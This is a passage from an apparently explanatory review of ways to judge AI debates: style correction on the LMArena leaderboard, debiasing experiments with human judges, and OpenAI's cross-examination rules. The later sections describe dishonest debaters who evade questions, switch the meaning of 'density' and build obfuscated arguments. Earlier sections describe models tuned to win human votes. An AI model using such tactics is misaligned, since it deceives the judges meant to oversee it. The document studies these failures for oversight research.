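With 100 votes, sampling error alone gives the corrected figure a 95% interval from 34% to 53%, so the winner would still be uncertain. A correction like this is more useful for ranking debaters over thousands of votes than for settling one question. It also can't help a councillor who decides alone, since there is no average to correct.

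The coefficients may not measure bias either. A model probably writes more when it has more to say, so part of the 0.249 length coefficient could reflect a reasonable preference for content. If half of it did, the right correction for length in the example would be 0.26, and the vote would end in a tie. LMSYS acknowledges this difficulty, noting that step-by-step reasoning may make a response both longer and better. The coefficient for one feature can also partly reflect the effect of another. For list items, γ fell from 0.111 when LMSYS corrected for formatting alone to 0.031 when it also corrected for length.

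The correction moved several well-known models a long way. The table gives their places in the overall ranking.

| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |

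Two small models that wrote long, heavily formatted responses fell in the ranking, and two that wrote more plainly rose. But the new places depend on which features the researchers included. Claude 3 Opus could be 14th, 8th or 10th, and the Gemini model kept its original place only because two corrections cancelled out. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. It also had no answer key to check the rankings against, so the changes show that presentation affected the old ranking, but not that the new one is more accurate.

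Scale AI also controls for style in its own leaderboard, as described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public and lets users add terms to the model, so a researcher with enough debate verdicts could fit the same model to them.

### Tone, and the Llama 4 episode

Within a year, newer models on the site seemed more emotional than older ones. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the formula to cover emojis and tone. An AI model sorted responses into five classes, from very negative to very positive (extremely enthusiastic and cheerful). Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other class except the mildly negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative responses, perhaps because some users ask a model to insult them for fun.

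These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because the models that write cheerfully may also be better. In the regression, which controls for each model's strength, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The emoji count made almost no difference. Still, these figures suggest that if an organiser neutralised the tone of only one side of a debate, that side would lose some votes.

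Correcting for tone lowered the rank of Grok-3 and of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. The Llama entry was already controversial. Meta had advertised its high score on the leaderboard, and LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta did attribute the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" in its announcement, which Willison also quotes, but presented the score as evidence for the model as a whole.

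LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The customized version was still ninth in an uncorrected ranking that LMArena calculated from votes it released in July. The two ranks come from different dates and methods, and The Decoder points out that neighbouring models often have nearly the same score, so the gap between 9th and 32nd looks larger than it is. The versions may also have differed in more than style.

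Even so, the developer in this episode adapted a model to people's votes and did much better in them as a result. The danger is that models could adapt to a debate judge in the same way if the judge's verdicts are used in training. The sequence also suggests that one cue can replace another, since researchers corrected for length and formatting in 2024 and were correcting for cheerfulness by 2025. They did not establish that the first correction caused the change in tone, and developers may instead have noticed that users like friendly models.

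People's preference for length did not seem to fade in the meantime. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable up to July 2025. However, style had different effects on responses based on web searches, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, so in August 2025 the site went back to the uncorrected formula for them. Organisers can subtract only the biases they have thought to measure, and in May 2026 Arena added terms for two more that it had found in votes from inside ordinary chats. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

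In a preliminary study of the leaderboard, the economist Caoui finds that users' tastes differ mainly over verbosity, tone, formatting and readability. A single coefficient for length therefore averages people who like long responses with people who dislike them, and subtracting it would correct some judges too much and others in the wrong direction.

### From answers to arguments

The people who cast these votes were all comparing answers rather than opposing arguments. Two responses on Arena may both be correct, or may differ only in how pleasant they are to read. In the data that LMArena described in 2025, about a quarter of new requests concerned coding and an eighth creative writing. For a poem, style is much of what the voter is supposed to judge. In a debate, the two sides can't both be right, and each debater has a reason to point out padding in the other's case. That could make the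 coefficients for length and tone smaller in debates, but they could also be larger if judges know less about the subject than Arena's users know about their own requests. If the coefficients don't carry over from chat to search on the same website, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to arguments.

The leaderboard can't show whether equal length or neutral style helps people judge answers, let alone arguments, because it doesn't record which answers were right. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, but the analysis of tone a year later was again observational. The debate experiments don't settle the question either. Khan and colleagues limited length in every debate, as did Carro and colleagues, who used 100-word turns, so neither study can show whether judges would have done worse without the limit. The detective debates compared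 plain speeches with longer ones, but the longer speeches also contained an extra reason.

A direct experiment would randomly assign human judges to one of four versions of each debate: the original, one with equal length, one in neutral style, and one with both. The longer and more confident text would be on the correct side in half of the debates. Average accuracy alone would be a poor measure, because a study would need about 37,000 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gain from removing the length cue in the earlier worked example.

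The experiment would need both debates in which the longer text is right and debates in which it is wrong. With only the second kind, about 150 people in each group would be enough, but an instruction to vote for the shorter text would do even better than rewriting, and that instruction would fail when the longer text was right. To test whether the rewriter was repairing bad arguments, the experiment would also need sound and unsound arguments for the same answer, with judges rating each one before and after rewriting.

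## Making the judge state the strongest opposing point

An organiser can also leave the debaters' texts alone and require the judge, before her verdict counts, to think about why the side she is rejecting might be right.

In the least demanding version, the judge is told to "consider the opposite" silently, and nobody checks whether she does. In a more demanding version, she writes down reasons against her provisional verdict. In the most demanding version, she restates the losing side's case in words its advocate would accept. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes a rule of this kind from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted critics to restate a position so well that its holder would thank them for the wording.

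Suppose the councillor is inclined to believe the bus lane worked. If she considers the opposite silently, she may wonder whether something else explains the fall in accidents, think of nothing, and move on. If she has to write a reason against her view, she might write that one year's figures prove little, which is a fair point but not the one the second debater made. To restate the second debater's case, she has to write something like "Accidents fell by a quarter on every large street, so this one would probably have had about 30 even without the lane." She would find it hard to write that without seeing that it leaves the first debater with no evidence.

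### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases share a cause Francis Bacon had already described: people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, asking a judge to be fair won't help much, because a judge who has thought of only one side may sincerely believe she is being fair. She needs an instruction to look for the evidence she has missed.

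Lord and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 150 people. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People usually find more fault with the study they dislike, and can come away from mixed evidence more convinced than before. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second instruction reduced the bias more.

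The other experiment was about impressions of personality. People judging whether a stranger is outgoing tend to look for signs that she is, and forget to look for signs that she is shy. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments this worked better than the appeal to fairness. That counts against the suspicion that participants were just trying to please the experimenters, since an appeal to fairness makes it even more obvious what the experimenters want.

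The death-penalty experiment measured whether people rated mixed evidence evenly, not whether they could recognise a sound study. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty gives the study she likes 7 points out of 10 and the other 3, and after considering the opposite gives both 5. Her bias is gone, but if the study she liked had the better control group, her first ratings were closer to the truth. In the choice model, her prior opinion acts like a surface cue. The experiment shows that the instruction can shrink that cue's coefficient, but not whether it changes bS, the pull of soundness.

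The effect can also be explained without assuming that people think better. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of debiasing research, mentions two such explanations. People who have two possibilities in mind may split the difference, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer to express that. A debate judge can't choose a middle answer. If the councillor was 80% sure that the lane worked and considering the opposite makes her 60% sure, she still votes for the lane, though her stated confidence may be more realistic, which is useful to somebody deciding how far to rely on her.

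Later tests with numerical estimates found effects in the same direction. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts an anchor, a figure that tends to pull later estimates towards it, and the experts who listed arguments against the figure were less influenced by it. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* found a weaker effect among people rating a supplier after a favourable anchor. Those who considered the opposite put the chance of using the supplier again at 68%, against 74% for those who didn't. They also scored it lower on cost (5.75 against 6.21), but not clearly lower on service (5.09 against 5.30). The differences in cost and reuse are significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the technique increases the anchor's influence.

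### Three reasons or twelve

Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, review experiments in which considering the opposite failed or backfired because people tried to think of too many opposing reasons. They argue that people pay attention to how easily reasons come to mind as well as to the reasons themselves, so someone who struggles to find a twelfth objection to her view concludes that there can't be many good ones.

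In one experiment, students listed three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing in an exam, or listed nothing. Four weeks before the exam, those who listed nothing expected to finish studying 4.4 days ahead of it. Classmates who answered minutes before the exam reported finishing only 0.3 days ahead. Listing three reasons why they might fail made students' early predictions more realistic, but listing twelve did not. Listing twelve reasons why they might succeed also made the predictions more realistic, presumably because students who ran out of reasons became less optimistic.

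Schwarz and colleagues have good evidence that the difficulty of writing a long list of reasons, rather than the weakness of the later reasons, makes the list less convincing to its writer. First, people who only read someone else's list found a long one more convincing than a short one, while the people who had written the lists showed the opposite pattern. Second, the effect appears even when everyone writes the same number of reasons. In that experiment, people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas, learned who had won, and listed five ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to furrow their brows while writing, which produces a feeling of effort, became more convinced that the outcome had been predictable.

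Professionals show this effect too. In a study by Kadous and colleagues that the review describes, financial analysts who thought of two ways a company's plan might fail became less optimistic about it, but analysts who had to think of twelve did not. This study matters because most of the others come from Sanna, Schwarz and their collaborators, who proposed the theory.

Telling people to ignore the feeling of difficulty may not be enough. Sanna and Schwarz tried something similar after the 2000 American presidential election. The day before the election, participants predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by about five percentage points. In December, after he conceded, they tried to recall their predictions.

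| Task before recalling | Gore's lead, as predicted | Gore's lead, as recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 points | 0.6 points |
| List 12 ways Gore could have won | 5.3 points | 0.6 points |
| The same, then a remark that only people who know politics well may manage this | 4.7 points | 7.5 points |

Listing twelve ways didn't help on its own. The remark gave people another explanation for their difficulty, so they took their twelve reasons at face value and overcorrected. Their memories were wrong by about three points in the opposite direction, instead of four or five in the original one.

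These experiments suggest that asking a judge for one opposing point is better than asking for a list, though none of them tested a single point. One point should be easier to find than three. But asking for the strongest point makes the task harder, because the judge has to think of several and compare them. On an unfamiliar subject, even one may be hard to find.

In a debate, the judge can take the opposing point from the speeches of the side she leans against, so she has little searching to do. How easy the task feels depends on how simple that side's argument is. "Accidents fell from 40 to 30, so the lane worked" is easier to restate than a correct reply that runs through eight steps about traffic and recording methods. If the theory holds here, a judge who leans towards the truth would restate a simple falsehood easily and start to doubt herself. A judge who leans towards the falsehood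 would struggle with the eight steps and decide that she was right all along. The exercise would make judges rely less on their first impressions but favour simple arguments more.

Asking the judge to name just one assumption in the argument she favours might reduce the strain. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes interviews with people who had used prompts to question an AI system's plan for a writing task. One prompt drew attention to the plan's assumptions and another to what would happen if circumstances changed. Six participants preferred the prompt about assumptions, and one said it helped them see what the AI was relying on. Others called the prompts tiring or redundant. These preferences don't show whether the prompts improved accuracy, but a judge can name an assumption from the text in front of her, and in the bus lane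 debate this would lead her straight to the flaw.

### Reasons for and against in Swedish courts

In the largest experiment on written reasons, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (*Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, 2018) wrote to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who are not trained lawyers. Of these, 239 professional and 372 lay judges answered.

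The questionnaire described a trial for assault outside a cinema, in which one witness, Tony T, had served two years in prison for arms trafficking and illegal possession of weapons. Respondents had to say whether this counted against his credibility and, if so, whether it did so somewhat, clearly or strongly. Before answering, a randomly chosen group wrote down reasons why the conviction would matter and reasons why it wouldn't. Some wrote that Tony T had shown he was willing to break the law, and others wrote that he was now testifying under oath.

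Among the professionals, 79% of those who wrote reasons called the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76% of those who did not. The rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +14 percentage points. Among the lay judges, 61% of those who wrote reasons and 63% of those who did not called it irrelevant, with an interval from −11 to +9 points. Zenker and colleagues calculated an 87% probability that the exercise made professionals give the conviction less weight, and a 38% probability that it did so for lay judges. They consider even the 87% figure weak evidence. The two groups of professionals differed most visibly at the extreme, where seven of the 143 in the control group thought the conviction clearly or strongly damaging, but none of the 96 who had written reasons did.

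Even that small change may have another cause. Fewer people answered the longer questionnaire, and Zenker and colleagues excluded anyone who had left the reasons blank. The 96 who remained may have been more patient or less busy than the 143 who answered the shorter one, and might have avoided extreme answers anyway. There was also little bias to remove, since most respondents ignored the conviction from the start.

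The experiment also had no right answer. Zenker and colleagues counted it as debiasing if people who wrote reasons gave the conviction less weight, but someone who thinks arms traffickers make unreliable witnesses would count the same change as a mistake. So even a much larger effect would not have shown that the respondents judged better.

Their procedure does have one advantage over considering the opposite. People list reasons on both sides before deciding, so the procedure doesn't push them away from a correct first impression.

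### Reading an opposing case instead of writing one

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) compared writing counterarguments with reading ready-made ones, which takes less effort. Participants read a false report that firefighters who take risks are better at their jobs, and then learned that it was false. Of 366 people, 251 still believed it to some extent. Some of these then wrote at least three arguments against the claim, some read three ready-made ones, and some read an explanation of why people cling to retracted information. The table shows their average opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers favour the risk-takers.

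| Group | At the start | After the false report | After its retraction | After the technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote arguments | 4.01 | 5.70 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read arguments | 3.99 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Read about the bias | 3.97 | 5.83 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| No technique | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Reading arguments moved opinions almost three times as far as writing them. Siebert and Siebert suspect that some writers weren't willing to make the effort or couldn't think of good arguments, though they measured neither. The readers ended slightly below their starting point, which could be chance. A well-written text might have moved them just as far towards a false conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the text corrected a bias or only persuaded them.

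This result is discouraging for debate judges, because a judge has already read the other side's arguments. Considering the opposite was originally proposed because people fail to think of contrary evidence, and in a debate the opposing debater supplies that evidence. Writing down the strongest opposing point could then help only by making the judge take seriously what she has read. None of these experiments measured that effect separately.

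*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that opposing arguments written by AI systems also reversed people's verdicts on moral dilemmas that have no objectively correct answer. People who were unsure of their first verdict, or found the dilemma difficult, changed their minds more often.

Suppose that 60% of judges are right at first, and that stating the opposing case makes one in five switch sides, regardless of whether they were right. Accuracy falls to 56%. If 84% are right at first, as they were after the debates about hidden texts, judges who start out wrong must switch more than five times as often as the others to keep accuracy from falling. The technique is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy when judges are already usually right.

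Unsure people are more willing to switch, which could produce some of this selectivity if unsure judges are wrong more often. They were wrong more often in the debates about unfamiliar science, but in the detective debates, confidence did not indicate whether a judge was right.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that people did not become more selective about following an AI's advice when it addressed their own choices. A simulated AI system recommended an option and explained why it was better than the one the person had chosen or was likely to choose. People followed its bad advice about as often as when it explained only its own recommendation. The researchers point out that whenever the system was wrong, the alternative it discussed was even worse, so considering that alternative couldn't have helped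 anyone. They also suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own decision is more persuasive. Earlier research had found that people resist wrong advice better after committing to an answer, but the tailored explanation seems to have removed that benefit.

Some designs give the opposing role to an AI system throughout a discussion. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) built such a system for groups that make decisions with an AI recommendation. A devil's advocate can argue against either the recommendation or the majority of the group, according to the survey of earlier work in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025). Arguing against the recommendation helps most when the recommending system is often wrong, while arguing against the majority protects the minority whether or not it is right.

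People in the minority may value it in either case. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought deciding without the AI would take less energy if the outcome was going to be the same.

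*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a different kind of help by comparing groups that had an AI facilitator with groups that had none. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups reached the correct decision. With one, 26 of 46 did in each of two versions, one where the facilitator worked with individual members and one where it addressed the whole group. A facilitator is not a devil's advocate, so this isn't evidence that opposing arguments in particular help. It does show that experiments on AI help in deliberation can count correct decisions, which most of the studies of considering the opposite did not do.

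### When the judge copies the loser's summary

A debater can make it very easy for the judge to restate its case by ending its last speech with one quotable sentence. A judge in a hurry will paste that sentence into the form. The debater will accept it as a fair statement of its position, so she passes the strictest version of the exercise without having understood the argument.

Pasting in a sentence from the rejected side's summary may still affect the judge's verdict. She rereads the sentence just when she is supposed to take it seriously, and the firefighter experiment suggests that ready-made arguments are powerful. In effect, the rejected side gets an extra turn. If developers train debaters on the verdicts, both sides will learn to write summaries that work well in that turn.

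The organiser could reject any restatement that shares too many words with the transcript. This would stop pasting but not mechanical paraphrase, since a judge with an AI assistant could have the sentence reworded in seconds. Hiding the transcript while the judge writes would force her to put the point in her own words, but would also make the exercise partly a memory test, and she is more likely to forget a long, careful argument than a slogan.

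The councillor would find it harder to cheat if she had to apply the point to a new case. Suppose a school buys tablets and its test scores rise by a tenth, but so do scores at every other school in the region. She has to say what the second debater would think of the claim that the tablets worked. If she has understood the objection to the bus lane, she can answer in one sentence. The pasted sentence about accidents won't help. An assistant could still answer for her, so the organiser would have to make her do this part unaided.

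### Scoring the restatement

Brand and colleagues showed one way to score how well people represent a view they reject. They recruited 600 people from both sides of three British disputes, over veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit, and had each write three reasons their own side might give and three an opponent might give. Other people then rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written on an opponent's behalf passed if the opposing side agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason its own members gave for their view. Between 54% and 71% of these reasons passed, depending on the topic.

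Comparing imitations with genuine reasons was essential. Brand and colleagues also tried a fixed standard, under which a reason passed only if people on that side agreed or strongly agreed with it. Only 32% of the vegans' reasons for not being vegan passed, but this doesn't show that the vegans misunderstood the other side, because non-vegans rated their own side's reasons almost the same as the vegans' imitations (an average of 4.49 versus 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7).

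People who passed tended to think better of their opponents, but the size of the difference depended on the standard. In the dispute over veganism, 70% of those who passed by the fixed standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, against 44% of those who failed. By the standard that compared their reasons with genuine ones, the figures were 58% and 56%. People who often read about a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass by this second standard. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that members of both American parties could write convincing 100-word statements as supporters of the other. If most people can imitate their opponents, the score may not separate good judges from poor ones.

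These tests measure whether a restatement sounds right to the people who hold the view. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked raters how much they agreed with a reason, not whether it was valid. They also deleted insults before the rating, including one writer's remark about "idiots" who expect vaccines to make them magnetic. A judge who insulted the losing side in the same way could therefore score as well as one who took it seriously. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) had 203 people defend either their own or the opposite side, with the different aim of reducing hostility between opponents.

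Counting opposing arguments would be a worse measure. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, scores the variety of arguments people consider against their own position, and notes that varied perspectives don't imply a correct decision. A councillor who listed noise, cost, parking and the look of the paint would score higher than one who wrote only that accidents had fallen everywhere. A judge aiming for a high score would also have to produce a long list, which can backfire.

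In an AI debate, the losing advocate is a poor choice to mark the judge's restatement, because it is a machine trained to win. If the verdict counted only with its approval, it could reject accurate restatements that made its case look weak and hold out for a stronger case than it had made. A safer marker would be somebody who has no stake in the debate, doesn't know which way the judge leans, and works from a short list of the premises each argument needs. For the second bus lane argument, the restatement would have to include the fall on other streets and the implication that this street would have followed them, but it could leave out fuel prices.

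A high mark for the restatement would show only that the judge understood the opposing argument, because she can restate a fallacy accurately and still vote for it. The organiser would also have to record verdicts before and after the exercise, and check whether judges who restate the argument well abandon wrong verdicts more often than right ones. If they abandon both equally often, they have learned to describe the opposing argument but have not become better at assessing it.

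## Cross-examination between AI debaters

A judge who restates an argument can work only with what the debater chose to write. In cross-examination, someone questions the debater, and the answers count as evidence. The judge can ask the questions, but most work on AI debaters gives that task to the opponent, who usually knows better where an argument is weak.

The most detailed version comes from OpenAI, where researchers tested debate rules in 2019 and 2020 with people standing in for the AI debaters. *Writeup*, a progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on the second half of 2019, describes debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Such puzzles need little mathematics, but smart and attentive people often get them wrong. An honest debater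 defended the right answer, a dishonest one defended a wrong answer, and a judge who knew less physics had to decide which was right.

The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They first planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after a single explanation. They dropped this plan partly because checking against a fixed target was faster, and partly because they thought honesty should have a clear advantage, not merely a statistically detectable one.

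### Evasion in free text

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, judged the transcripts, but they tended to rush. The researchers then switched to very able and motivated judges, who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still did not work reliably.

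Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant and added a question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Some dishonest debaters also broke the problem into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. This worked best when the honest debater spent the debate attacking that breakdown instead of presenting a better one.

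Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that closer reading would not have solved the problem. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. Because the physicists can tell, the researchers wrote rules that let the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim.

Under these rules, each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, totaling at most 250 characters. Both then write objections to the other's argument, with the same limit. Each debater either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenges it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. The researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one, to make the test harder. The debate ends when neither debater challenges an objection or when it reaches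 the maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but it let them exploit ambiguous terms. A debater can't define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and a judge who concentrates on one claim may not notice that a word meant something else in another.

### Two meanings of "density"

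The ice puzzle can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose the floating block takes up 1,000 cubic centimetres, of which the air bubble fills 200. Ice weighs about 0.9 grams per cubic centimetre, so the 800 cubic centimetres of ice weigh 720 grams. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, here 720 cubic centimetres. The ice melts into the same amount of water, so the level stays the same. The dishonest debater has to argue that it falls, and makes three claims:

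1. The block's density is 0.9.
2. A floating block with a density of 0.9 has nine tenths of its volume under water, here 900 cubic centimetres.
3. The block melts into only 720 cubic centimetres of water, so the level falls.

"Density" can mean the density of the ice alone (0.9) or of the whole block with its bubble (0.72). The first claim is true only for the ice, and the second only for the whole block. If the honest debater challenges the first claim, the dishonest one replies that any textbook gives 0.9 as the density of ice, and if the honest debater challenges the second, that it is simply the law of flotation. Both replies are correct, but they use different meanings of "density", and a judge who follows only one dispute won't see the switch.

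Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem with the phrase "the iceberg's displacement", where "the iceberg" included its trapped air in one claim but not in another. Honest debaters could ask for clarification or try to explain the switch, but neither worked reliably within the character limit.

Their remedy has four steps:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organiser saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment. For an AI system, this means the model and the text it had seen so far.
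2. The opponent later sends the copy a question of at most 200 characters, such as "Does 'density' in claim 1 count the volume of the bubble?"
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing written since the statement, so it doesn't know which claim is under attack. The opponent can ask the question about ten times, and the copies can't communicate with each other.
4. The opponent decides what to challenge and can quote the questions and answers to the judge as part of its argument. The rest of the questioning takes up none of the judge's time.

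The dishonest debater now has no safe answer.

| What the copies answer | What the honest debater does |
|---|---|
| Only the ice counts | Challenges claim 2, because the share under water depends on the whole block and is 72% |
| The bubble counts too | Challenges claim 1, because 720 grams divided by 1,000 cubic centimetres is 0.72 |
| Some say one, some the other | Quotes the contradictory answers |
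| They refuse to say | Rephrases the question, then quotes the refusal |

In the first case, the judge knows from the questioning where the error is, but it isn't obvious to her because she still needs to understand why the whole block matters. In the second, she only has to check a division.

Barnes told Filan that she had first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. That would have been impossible, because an opponent can take a debate in too many directions. The idea of questioning an earlier version of the debater came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss.

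The saved copies also widen the range of problems that debate can settle in theory. Irving and colleagues had shown that ideal debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this to any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is thought to be larger. Such a problem may involve a computation whose intermediate states are too large to describe to the judge. Without cross-examination, a debater can describe a state vaguely and reinterpret it whenever the opponent gets close to the error. A saved copy can't do this, because it has no record of what was said after it was saved. The opponent can ask it for a single digit of any state, and then keep halving the disputed stretch of the computation until only one step is left for the judge to check.

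### How well it works with people

People can't be copied, so the OpenAI researchers needed substitutes for saved copies of the debaters. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the disputed statement. The opponent commits to an answer, and the debate resumes from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. In another version, each side has two people, and a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

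Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They don't compare debates with and without it, and no controlled comparison seems to have been published since. In the interview with Filan, Barnes called "experiments" a slightly strong word for what the team had done. People played the game as cunningly as they could, and the researchers changed the rules when dishonesty succeeded.

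This is a sensible way to find loopholes, but it makes it hard to tell how much each rule contributes. The researchers changed several rules within a few months, so a rise in accuracy could have come from any of them. They also changed who could judge, later accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such people may be better than most at noticing a contradiction.

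A controlled test of cross-examination could be fairly small. With about 200 judges in each group, each giving one verdict, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 80% to the target of 90%.

Training AI debaters under these rules could also produce strange behaviour. A dishonest debater benefits if its opponent can't predict its answers, but its copies have to agree with one another. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move but can't coordinate privately. They suspect the game has no stable solution.

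### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Questioning works against ambiguous arguments because the honest debater knows what is wrong with them. Barnes found an exception when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that they squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but could not say where the error was.

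At the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and the long argument for it contains a few errors, but neither knows where they are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because almost every step in the flawed argument is also correct.

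Long arguments with one hard-to-find false claim are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but identifying it requires knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each claim the same way, using another uncertain statement, to get four claims of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

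In a physics debate, the debater chooses intermediate claims that an honest person might make and that would probably be true if its answer were right. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied, but their evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had written and reviewed a number of these arguments but had not shown robustly that the method works. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically.

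By then the rules also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knows where the error is can do this several times, reach the error and win the points back, while a dishonest one who searches an honest argument for an error keeps losing points. An obfuscated argument removes this advantage, because the honest debater doesn't know which direction to choose.

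Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater isn't hiding a second meaning of a word, and its copies can answer every question about the argument consistently. Barnes and Christiano list cross-examination as the remedy for ambiguous words, but say they have no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

Questions could still show how uncertain a long argument is. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, and the copies give each an independent 99% chance of being correct. The chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so a debater who calls the conclusion nearly certain has contradicted its own answers. But the same calculation would count against honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest arguments, and each had grown to around 30 claims with less than half of the structure in place. The judge often had to be at least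 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater at the end of such an argument, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

Another suggestion, from a reader, was for both debaters to write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's text. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down, and the hope had been that debate could verify much longer ones.

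Later work tries to solve the problem with probabilities. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a protocol in which one debater breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is, instead of having to find a hidden flaw. The first debater must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The method covers only problems that can be divided in a sufficiently stable way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems and points out that the earlier one's guarantees hold only on average and under a weaker notion of equilibrium. Both advances are theoretical and don't show whether a person can tell that a claim deserves a probability of 96% instead of 99%.

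### When the judge or a third party asks

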